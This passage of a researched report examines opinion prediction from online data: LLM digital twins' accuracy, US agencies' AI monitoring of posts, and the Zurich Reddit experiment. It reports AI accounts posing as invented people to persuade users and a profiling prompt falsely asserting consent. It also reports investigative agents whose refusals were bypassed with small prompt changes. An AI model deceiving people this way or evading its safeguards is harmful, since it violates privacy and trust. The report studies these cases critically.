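| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
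|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers get an accuracy of 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Using more than 500 of a person's answers instead of no information about them added just 0.014, and the full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographics. The correlation did improve, which means the full twins were better mainly at ranking people. As in the hospital example, a model can rank people well and still get their scores wrong.

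Correlations were lower still for political questions, which makes twins less useful for predicting how a particular person will vote on an issue such as rent control. These twins also used better data than most stance models do, since they drew on answers people had given to researchers rather than on public posts.

Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but none helped. The best correlation from any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

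### How the twins differed from their originals

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions that they looked for after seeing the main results, so these findings are more exploratory than the accuracy scores.

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no information about anyone (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it was imitating (0.252).

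The twins also relied on stereotypes. The gap between the full twins and twins given only demographics was smaller again, at 0.132. A model given hundreds of Joan's answers may therefore still reply mostly as it would for any woman of her age, income and party. This result counts against the idea that more data about a person will free them from assumptions about their group.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and think it plausible that such people are better represented in the model's training data. If the twins, like moderates, seldom give extreme answers, that could more simply explain part of their greater accuracy for moderates. Whatever the cause, a city that consulted twins instead of residents about rent control would probably misrepresent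 its poorer tenants the most.

Some of the twins' opinions seemed to come from the model itself. Compared with the people they were modeled on, the twins were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. The last two differences could mislead a company that used twins to find out whether people mind being profiled.

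The fifth distortion was hyper-rationality: the twins' answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's did. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found examples of this using newer models and the same panel's original answers. One question tests whether an irrelevant number sways people's guesses about the number of African countries. Three of the models gave the right answer, 54, in at least 92% of cases. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. Someone who used these twins to plan a vaccination campaign would expect little opposition.

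### Good on average, poor on individuals

Earlier studies of digital twins reported much better results. One built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85%. Another, which introduced the panel that Peng and colleagues later used, reported 88%. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. In the second study the raw accuracy was 72%, so people must have matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72 ÷ 0.88). Dividing is reasonable, since no model can be expected to predict a person better than that person's own answers do, but the 88% does not mean that a twin gets 88 of 100 answers right.

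The choice of correlation matters even more. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while the interview study calculated them across questions for each person. For example, a twin could give the same answers for everybody on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of its instructions.

| Statement | Joan | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords should repair broken heating | 7 | 6 |
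| The city should cap rents | 2 | 4 |
| Landlords should be able to evict without notice | 1 | 2 |

Across the three statements, the correlation between Joan's answers and her twin's is 0.93. The twin has learned that nearly everyone wants heating and almost no one wants sudden evictions, so it would score similarly high for most of her neighbours. But it has missed that Joan opposes rent control. Comparing people's answers with the twin's predictions on the second statement alone would reveal this failure, because a twin that gives everyone a 4 does not distinguish between them.

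Zhang and Ma's models were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate across 17 decision tasks, and the correlations within each person's set of answers were medium to large. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

Even the twins' averages were only moderately good, differing from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging the answers of about ten real people would have been roughly as accurate, however many twins one used. The twins' advantage is that they need no new participants. To get the same correlation from a conventional statistical model, the researchers had to train it on about 180 people's answers to each new question.

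### Facts that someone can check

The dossiers' score of 8.2 out of 10 and the twins' score of 0.748 measure different things. The volunteers were rating claims, most of which were already either true or false. If the agent reports that Joan has a sister in another city, a birth record or a phone call could settle it. If her twin predicts her support for rent control at 70 out of 100, the only way to test that number is to ask Joan, who may be undecided and might answer differently next week.

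An inferred claim can still be checkable. The agent inferred the home address that one volunteer thought was private, but anyone could confirm it by visiting. Other claims in a dossier can be more like opinions. The accusation that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements was a judgement about their honesty, although records could at least have shown that the achievements were real.

The difference between a recorded fact and a prediction matters most when someone wants a mistake corrected. Joan can show that she never lived at an address listed in her file. But if the file describes her as a likely supporter of rent control and she denies it, a reader may conclude that she is hiding her opinion, particularly if she has a reason to.

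### What a correlation means for Joan

Correlations in this field are often between 0.2 and 0.4, but it is hard to tell from a correlation how often a prediction about one person is right. A clearer measure is the chance that, if the model places Joan in the top half for support of rent control, she really belongs there.

Assume that predicted and actual scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation r. Draw two lines through a point on a page, one for each score, so that the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = r. Each person is then like an arrow from that point in a random direction, and their two scores depend on how far the arrow reaches along each line. The scores fall on opposite sides of their medians only if the arrow points into one of two wedges that each have angle θ. Together the wedges take up a share θ/π of all directions,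 so

P(really above the median, if predicted above it) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Peters and Matz found an average correlation of r = 0.29 for personality scores from Facebook posts. The angle whose cosine is 0.29 is about 73°, so the scores would be right about 59% of the time (1 − 73/180), compared with 50% for guessing.

| Correlation | Example | Chance that "above the median" is right |
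|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Peng and colleagues' digital twins | 56% |
| 0.29 | Personality from Facebook posts | 59% |
| 0.43 | Income from Facebook profiles | 64% |
| 0.90 | Invented | 86% |
| 0.99 | Invented | 95% |

These figures are approximate because real survey answers don't follow a perfect bell curve, but they still show how much a correlation must rise before a label about one person becomes dependable.

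An error range makes the same point. Say that support for rent control has an average of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the model places Joan one standard deviation above its average prediction. At r = 0.29, the best estimate of her real support is

50 + 0.29 × 20 ≈ 56

and the range that has a 95% chance of containing it is

56 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 18 to 93

Without any prediction, the range would have been 11 to 89. The model raised the estimate by six points and narrowed the range by about three, so Joan could still be anything from a firm opponent to an enthusiast.

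Errors about individuals matter much less to a campaign with 10,000 names. About 2,030 of the 5,000 people the model puts in the top half don't belong there, but on average those 5,000 will be almost half a standard deviation more supportive than the rest, which helps the campaign decide where to send leaflets. If it contacts only the tenth with the highest predicted scores, about 70% of them will be above the median. The same predictions are still a poor basis for any claim about Joan. Using them is more dangerous when the decision is about her, and more dangerous again when an agency screens millions of people for something rare.

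### Why guesses pass for facts

A system that estimates opinions usually returns a single answer. Joan's file will contain "supports rent control", or perhaps "70", but not "somewhere between 18 and 93". Some designs make this worse by not letting the model answer "unknown". Readers can make use of uncertainty when it is reported. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported an experiment in which people decided whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who had only a forecast temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Uncertainty is easier to use with weather, because people have a lifetime's experience of wrong forecasts and find out the next morning whether the latest one was right. Still, the result is evidence against omitting the range for fear of confusing people.

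Correct details can also make guesses more believable. If a file has Joan's street, employer and half-marathon time right, a reader will be inclined to believe what it says about her politics, even though that claim came from a completely different kind of process. 爱范儿 makes this point about errors in the dossiers, but without experimental evidence. The volunteers' ratings could not have tested it, because each volunteer was reading about themselves and already knew the details. A proper test would give strangers the same false claim, either alone or among true ones, and compare how many believed it in each case.

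Added detail can make a story more convincing when it should make it less so. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, which fitted the description better. A dossier adds hundreds of such details. If ten details each have a 95% chance of being right, independently, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

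Linda's case also resembles stereotyping by a digital twin. A model given the information that Joan is a nurse who rents will produce a view that fits a stereotype of nurses who rent. A reader who holds the same stereotype will think the view is right, even though the prediction adds no information about Joan.

Readers may also mistake an average for the accuracy of a single prediction. "The twins are 88% accurate" describes a whole set of answers from many people, not whichever prediction is on the screen. People with statistical training make a closely related mistake. In experiments published in 2023, Sam Zhang, Jake Hofman and colleagues showed research results to medical professionals, data scientists and academics. Some saw only how precisely the researchers had estimated an average, while others also saw how much individuals varied. The first group overestimated the size of the effect.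 A study with thousands of users can estimate a correlation of 0.29 very precisely, but that precision has no bearing on how predictable any one user is.

Finally, people may defer to a prediction because a machine produced it. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person, including when forecasting how attractive one person would find another. But Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found in 2015 that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was still better than a human forecaster.

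People seem to lose trust in a dossier when they see its mistakes, but mistakes in predicted opinions are hard to spot. A reader who finds a cat listed as someone's sister will doubt the dossier at once. If a model is wrong about Joan's view of rent control, the employer or official who reads the file will probably never find out, and so will have no reason to trust the next file less.

None of these experiments used predictions from social-media data, so they show how people could over-read such predictions but not how often they do. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who asked 68 specialists, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and their digital twins. The range of their estimates included the true effect in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins. These specialists were therefore poor at predicting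 where a twin would go wrong, and a manager who buys predictions from a vendor is unlikely to do better.

### When the predictions are right

One reply to these worries is that false predictions will become rarer as models quickly improve, and that correct ones may then do more harm. For recorded facts, correct predictions probably do more harm already. Most of what the agent wrote was true, and what alarmed the volunteers was often true as well: the affair, a relative in a psychiatric institution, a father who had gone missing years before. Antipov reports that 27% of the respondents saw a high potential for harm if the information came out. A researcher on the deanonymisation study told CyberScoop that the capability is a "large scale invasion of privacy", an objection that applies even when the results are correct. According to iTnews, the researchers expect future models to be both more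 accurate and cheaper.

The reply is weaker for opinions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no better twins than GPT-4.1, and Zhang and Ma's newer models still had low correlations across people. The LLM is also not the only limit. Peng and colleagues trained the conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, along with all the panel's earlier answers, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The earlier answers apparently didn't contain much more information about the new ones for a better model to find.

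More relevant data could improve predictions even where a more capable model doesn't. When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality test, the models predicted nearly as well from a selection of closely related answers as from the full set, and worse from demographics alone. An agent skilled at investigation might find the one comment in which Joan gave her view of rent control, or a petition she signed in 2019. It would then have less to guess about her opinion, though she may have changed her mind since. This is the most plausible way for predictions about named people to become much more accurate, and it relies more on searching for evidence than on inferring character.

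Greater accuracy would not stop readers from over-reading a file either. They learn to check a file that is wrong about half of what it says, but stop checking when only three claims in a hundred are wrong. The person those three claims describe will then find it harder to convince anyone that the file is mistaken.

Correct and incorrect predictions also call for different remedies. Error ranges, an "unknown" option and a right to correction would protect Joan from a false label, but they would not help the volunteer whose affair came to light. That person had relied on what lawyers call practical obscurity, where facts are available but not worth anyone's time to collect. Hiding such facts deliberately is difficult. 爱范儿 reports that when the researchers planted false personal details online as decoys for one volunteer, the agent wrote in the dossier that the person seemed to be obscuring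 things on purpose. The most successful decoy, an invented girlfriend, used up an extra 5% of the agent's budget.

Of the volunteers, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse to carry out such investigations, and 14% said they should usually help. The researchers withheld the details of their agent. They want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as the companies do for cyberattacks. Refusals alone look like a weak defence, because small changes to the prompt got around them every time in the deanonymisation experiments. Paleka and colleagues also argue for legal limits, because they think that without them AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power" over people's speech and privacy.

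## United States government monitoring of opinions on social media

US agencies have read people's public posts for more than a decade, mostly to check visa holders and look for threats. They went further in 2025, when the State Department began using AI to look for foreign students who seemed to support Hamas. That year, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), also set out to have contractors sort posts about the agency into positive, neutral and negative. Official documents and a lawsuit have since revealed much about what officials want these systems to do, but almost nothing about how often the systems are wrong.

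### The visa review and the unions' lawsuit

Axios reported on 6 March 2025, citing senior officials, that the State Department was starting an effort called "Catch and Revoke". AI would help staff review the accounts of tens of thousands of student-visa holders, and the department would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the US lists as terrorist organizations. Axios did not explain how the software would distinguish support for Hamas from sympathy with civilians in Gaza.

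Officials also got names from sources other than AI. In July 2025, Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified in a separate case in Boston that his staff had checked more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission, a website that names people it accuses of promoting hatred of Israel or Jews. He said they had written between 100 and 200 reports on protesters. A student who lost a visa that spring may therefore have come to officials' attention through a website rather than through AI.

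On 16 October 2025 the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued both departments in a federal court in New York. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, helps represent them. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) alleges that the government uses AI to find visa holders and permanent residents whose views it dislikes, and then punishes them. It also alleges that the programme has silenced citizens, because they live and work with the people it targets.

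According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions also allege that officials used public threats to frighten people out of speaking, and that the government required people reapplying for visas to set their profiles to public and counted a refusal against them. The unions want the court to declare the programme unlawful and stop it.

According to a March 2026 Law360 report, the government replied that the unions lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. Standing is a serious obstacle for anyone who challenges surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the Army's monitoring of civilian protest, the Supreme Court held that people can't sue merely because knowing about the monitoring discourages them from speaking. The unions answered that their members had suffered real injuries to their First Amendment rights to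 free speech and association.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the unions could sue over harm to themselves and on behalf of their members. At this stage a court generally assumes that plausible allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the programme works as the unions describe, or that it is illegal. The unions now have a chance to demand records, which might show for the first time how many people the software flagged and why.

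### ICE's plan to monitor posts about itself

ICE began its own project by seeking contractors to find "negative" discussion of the agency and its leaders, The Intercept reported in February 2025. In a draft statement of objectives, ICE said that threats against its staff had increased over two years and had spread from the internet to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes.

Some tasks in the draft are ones a security firm would do for any threatened executive, such as checking whether a home address is online. Others are much broader. The contractor would monitor all social-media activity in real time, label its sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and report the total number of negative references to ICE. It would also supply "psychological profiles", which are listed without explanation. If personality scores from posts are as weak as those in the Facebook studies,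 such a profile would be poor evidence that someone is dangerous.

After someone made a threat, the contractor would search their earlier posts for signs of a "proclivity for violence". The draft's examples include pictures of weapons, but also empathy with a group that has violent tendencies. The contractor would then try to find the person's full name, Social Security number, likely addresses, employer and car registration, and report within 24 hours.

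Suppose Joan, the invented nurse, worked in an American hospital and posted that ICE agents should stay off the wards. Her post is negative about ICE but threatens nobody. Including it in the day's count of negative references would not by itself harm her. But software, or a contractor with hundreds of posts to read, might misclassify it as a threat, which would start the search for her address.

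Other plans concern finding people to deport. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*, drawing on records obtained by Wired, describes plans for 12 contractors at a centre in Vermont and 16 at one in California to search platforms for leads. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) criticises the same kind of round-the-clock programme, for which ICE had issued a request for information. Agencies use such requests to find out what companies could offer, so they are evidence of an intention rather than a working system.

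In December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that the project to monitor posts about ICE had gone beyond the early draft. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a DHS document from May 2025 gives contractors broad authority to track posts on Facebook, X, Reddit, Bluesky and other platforms. It allows them to use facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and create psychological profiles. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the government also wanted daily summaries of negative references to ICE.

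So ICE has both proposed and authorised the monitoring. It is much less clear what contractors have done with that authority. Neither Maxwell nor Wilkins says how many people were profiled, and a contract can require features that the software doesn't have.

The investigation includes one case of a named person, the content creator Paigelynn Gonyea. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached her at a New York polling site where she was working and gave her a written warning about a post naming Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They wanted her to take the post down and sign the warning, but she refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted Ross's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not faced charges, and has filed a public records request for the evidence. Maxwell does not report whether software found the post, so the case is not yet evidence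 of an error by a monitoring tool.

### What an earlier ICE tool did

DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) gives a more detailed official description of an older system, Giant Oak Search Technology, which ICE first piloted in 2014. The document is a partly redacted form that officials completed in 2019. ICE staff uploaded 30 to 50 pieces of information about each person of interest, such as names, addresses, account names and college course. The tool searched the web, social media, commercial databases and its own store of pages that it predicted would disappear from search engines. It returned links, accounts, photographs, addresses and a diagram of the person's family and associates.

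The people under investigation were not US citizens or permanent residents, but their associates could be citizens or residents. If Joan were friends with a foreign student under investigation, she might appear in the diagram without being a target herself.

Staff then checked whether the results were about the right person, and they selected anything useful. Each selection affected how the tool ranked results in later searches. This could make the tool more helpful, but it could also reinforce a bias. For example, if staff kept selecting posts about one religion, the tool might learn to put such posts first. The form doesn't show that this happened. ICE also set alerts for some visa applicants so that new material would prompt another check.

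404 Media reported in 2023 that the system scored results out of 100 for relevance to the user's mission. A relevance score of 80 does not mean that a person has an 80% chance of being dangerous, though it is easy to misread it that way.

A separate ICE office used the tool to protect staff. The office chose words that might imply violence towards ICE, along with the names of threatened officials, and received a daily report of matching posts. Analysts passed on only the threats they found credible. This method was crude, but its purpose was to find threats of violence. The 2025 plan adds a count of people's negative opinions, which is not needed to find threats.

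No agency appears to have published an error rate for any of these tools, either overall or for different groups. In 2017 the DHS inspector general reported that the department's pilots for screening social media lacked criteria for measuring whether they worked. In one pilot, officials had concluded that an automated tool was not viable and that manual review was better at finding the right accounts. In 2023 the New York Times reported on documents in which intelligence officials had found that collecting visa applicants' account names added little or nothing to screening for terrorism.

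Current language models are far better at interpreting posts than the software in those pilots was, so the old results may underestimate what agencies can now do. But officials who buy a better model still need to test it on the people and languages they monitor. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*, a survey of DHS programmes, found that officials rarely discuss the programmes' effectiveness or risks when they testify to Congress.

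### An illustration: a million people and 1,000 real cases

The rarer a trait is, the more the false positives outnumber the correct flags, and very few people plan violence. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agency screens a million people, of whom 1,000 really are planning violence, with a tool that is right about 90% of them and about 90% of everyone else:

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

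wrong flags = 999,000 × 0.10 = 99,900

The tool flags 100,800 people, fewer than 1 in 100 of whom are planning violence. It also misses 100 people who are. A much better tool, right 99% of the time about both groups, would flag 990 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 10 of every 11 flags would still be false.

Human review helps a great deal, but it has to be very accurate. If each check took ten minutes, 28 reviewers, as many as ICE planned for its two centres, would need about 15 weeks of full-time work to get through the 100,800 flags. If they recognised all 900 real cases and cleared 98% of the others, they would still wrongly pass on 1,998 people, more than twice the number of real cases. The 98% figure is optimistic if reviewers tend to trust a score because a machine produced it.

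The errors may also affect some groups more than others. For example, 100,000 of the million people might write in a dialect that the tool handles badly, though they are no more likely than anyone else to be planning violence. The tool might then wrongly flag 30% of the harmless people in this group, compared with a little under 8% of those in the rest of the population.

| | Dialect speakers | Everyone else |
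|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Real cases | 100 | 900 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 810 |
| Wrongly flagged | 29,970 | 69,930 |

The totals are the same as before, and the tool is still right 90% of the time overall. But dialect speakers make up 10% of the population and 30% of the people it wrongly flags.

Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained to detect hate speech were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English, largely because the human labels in their training data had the same bias. Religious language can cause similar errors. The Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", can describe a suicide bomber but also someone who died in an accident, so a tool that treats it as praise for terrorism will flag many grieving Muslims.

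Monitoring opinions poses a further difficulty because officials must first decide what counts as a real case. Whether someone is planning to attack a building is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find out, but whether a student's post "supports Hamas" depends partly on how the official defines support. A model could match the official's judgement every time and still single out people for lawful political speech.

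### Public posts, real threats and human checks

Officials defend the monitoring partly by arguing that people chose to make their posts public. When US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) added a social-media question to an online form for foreign travellers, it said that answering was optional, that trained staff would see only public information, and that the question did not violate anyone's privacy. ICE's draft similarly bars contractors from entering restricted sites, getting around privacy restrictions or interacting with the people they watch.

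Publishing 400 posts over several years is different from publishing a profile compiled from them, even though a public post deserves less protection than a private message. US law has no general equivalent of the EU's special protection for data about political opinions. In its draft, ICE also asks for information that public posts don't normally reveal, including deleted messages and the websites someone visited before making a threat. A contractor probably could not supply that browsing history from public sources alone.

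The safety argument is stronger. Officials receive threats, some people act on them, and an agency that ignored a public threat against one of its employees would fail in its duty. Real-time alerts may help when someone posts that they are on their way to an office. This justifies searching for threats, and probably looking at the recent posts of someone who has made one. It doesn't explain why ICE needs to know how many people dislike it, although a security team might argue that a surge of hostility gives early warning of trouble. An agency could test that claim by checking whether such surges have come before attacks.

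Human review is the remaining safeguard. Under the older system, ICE employees examined the results themselves. The 2025 draft gives much of the early work to contractors, whom the government would "neither supervise" day to day nor tell how to do their work. DHS would still make the decisions, but an official who receives a finished report would be reading about a suspect whom someone else had already selected and described.

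Critics object above all to viewpoint discrimination, in which a government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. The First Amendment protects harsh criticism of officials, though not genuine threats of violence. A system that labels posts by whether they are negative about an agency sorts lawful speech by viewpoint, even if the agency never acts on the labels. It is uncertain whether the sorting alone is unconstitutional. The unions have a clearer argument when officials cancel a visa or threaten someone because a post was labeled negative.

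The government has used social media to target critics before. According to the Brennan Center, ICE used it to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, to find members to arrest, and to compile dossiers on their activities and friends. This did not require sentiment software, but automation would let an agency do the same to many more groups with the same number of staff.

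Mistakes can also last a long time. The ACLU pointed out in *The Many Problems With the Trump Administration’s Plan*, an older criticism of DHS record-keeping, that social-media search results might stay in immigrants' files for decades, with no stated standard for their accuracy. A wrong label could resurface when someone applies for citizenship, long after the post that led to it is gone.

### What people stop saying

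Surveillance has a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, reports that, according to an ICE document, users can opt out of the ICE programme by not posting, which comes close to offering self-censorship as the remedy. According to Maxwell, the programme's August 2025 privacy assessment states that people will not be told when the agency collects their information.

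Some of the best evidence on chilling effects comes from the period after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, identified 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords DHS had used to monitor social media. He reported in 2016 that views of these articles fell abruptly after the revelations, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the comparison, and then continued to decline. Other events could have contributed to the fall, but its timing suggests that the revelations discouraged people from reading about subjects such as al-Qaeda, even though doing so was legal and nobody had threatened them.

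Elizabeth Stoycheff studied opinions more directly in an experiment with 255 people, also published in 2016. She reminded some of them of government monitoring, then asked how willing they would be to comment on or share a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, and this effect occurred mainly among those who considered surveillance justified. Participants only said what they would do about an invented post, so the experiment can't measure how many real posts people withhold because of monitoring.

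Neither study involved people who could lose their right to live in the country because of a post. The effect is probably larger on visa holders than on Wikipedia readers because they have far more to lose, and the unions say it has already silenced some of their members. A fair test would compare how visa holders and similar citizens changed their posting after March 2025. This would be difficult because the people most affected have good reason not to share their accounts with researchers.

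If critics do fall silent, the government's measurements of opinion will also become less accurate. ICE could record fewer negative posts about itself even as more people come to dislike it.

### The Postal Service and a proposed ban

The government has also monitored people on the right. In March 2021, under President Biden, analysts in the Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program tracked talk of protests against lockdowns and 5G, including on right-leaning Parler and Telegram accounts. Yahoo News revealed this a month later, and Republicans in Congress demanded an explanation. The Postal Service's inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the programme's searches that spring exceeded its legal authority.

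Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) uses this case and the plans of ICE and the State Department to argue for a ban that both parties could support. The advocacy group wants Congress to forbid any law-enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyze the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The ban would cover most local police forces, because they receive some federal money. Police could still read a particular suspect's public posts.

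The group objects to the government scoring everyone's opinions at all, even correctly, so the proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on accuracy. A limit on error rates would become easier to meet as models improved. A ban on buying is also fairly easy to check, because contracts leave records. Both the 2025 draft and the Giant Oak form became public through such records.

Much would depend on how Congress defined a "whole population". The definition would seem to cover ICE's count of negative posts about itself, but the agency could reply that it searches only for posts that mention ICE. The visa review might not be covered at all, since it examines a list of known people and the State Department is not mainly a law-enforcement agency. A ban on sentiment analysis would also not clearly cover a model that lists people whom officials may want to look at without labeling posts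 positive or negative. To protect Joan and a foreign student equally, a law would need to restrict what agencies may infer about people's opinions, whatever they call the software.

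## Consent: the Zurich experiment on Reddit and the BluePrint dataset

Academic researchers also profile people without their consent, and two projects from 2025 did so in very different ways. A team linked to the University of Zurich secretly profiled Reddit users and argued with them through fake accounts. The BluePrint team only collected activity from Bluesky and tried to make individuals hard to find in the dataset.

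### AI comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers answered 1,061 posts with AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft of its results, describes how the team randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, LLMs received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate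 replies, another LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unknown" for every trait, unlike the prompts Alizadeh and colleagues used. But it included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

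Suppose Joan, the invented nurse, posts on the forum that she opposes rent control. The profiling model infers from her post history that she is probably a progressive woman in her thirties. A model then writes a reply to suit this profile, in which another nurse describes how a rent cap let her stay in her flat. Joan doesn't know that this nurse doesn't exist, or that the reply is based on a profile of her.

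The real comments included equally personal inventions. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience and 46% referred to other people's identities. The 46% does not measure how often the models used a profile, because it includes passing mentions of groups such as teenagers, and the released data do not show which comments were personalised.

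### Whether the profiles helped

Personalised replies won a delta on 18.0% of posts, compared with 16.8% for generic replies and 9.0% for the fine-tuned model. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each had about 160 posts, so the profiles gained roughly two extra deltas. The margin of error is much larger than that:

0.180 − 0.168 = 0.012

1.96 × √(0.180 × 0.820/160 + 0.168 × 0.832/160) ≈ 0.083

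The true effect of profiling could therefore range from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 9.5. The draft does not report how accurate the guessed traits were, so many profiles may also have been wrong.

Personalisation, the most intrusive part of the Reddit experiment, had no measurable benefit there, but other evidence is mixed. In two experiments on American political issues, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailored LLM messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a trial in which an LLM's advantage over human debaters shrank when it had no personal information about its opponent.

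All three conditions did far better than human commenters, who earned deltas for 2.7% of their replies. The gap is hard to interpret, partly because the AI accounts could invent a relevant life story whenever one was useful, while honest commenters had only their own experiences to draw on. The researchers also excluded more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted, leaving 478. Finally, a delta shows that someone found a reply persuasive at the time, so the results don't measure whether changes of opinion lasted.

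### The researchers' defence

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that they had checked every comment, and that people come to r/changemyview to have their views challenged. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), they also wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who meet a malicious bot don't know what it is.

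The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee's opinions are only recommendations. The committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators said that the committee had originally authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. If so, the committee never reviewed the part of the study that profiled people.

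After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and would not oppose publication. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

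It is still unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university maintains that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Zurich's data-protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her.

American rules don't bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful test of the researchers' defence. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions under which an ethics board may waive consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers should inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

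The Zurich team did try to inform people afterwards, but its claim of minimal risk is less convincing. Some people who posted about sexual violence received invented confessions in reply, and forum members now have reason to doubt that anyone they talk to there is real. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must tell participants about even low risks.

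The claim that consent was impracticable has also become harder to defend. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on covert persuasion in which participants gave informed consent at the start. The researchers told them how long the study would last and that they might see persuasive information. They also set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges.

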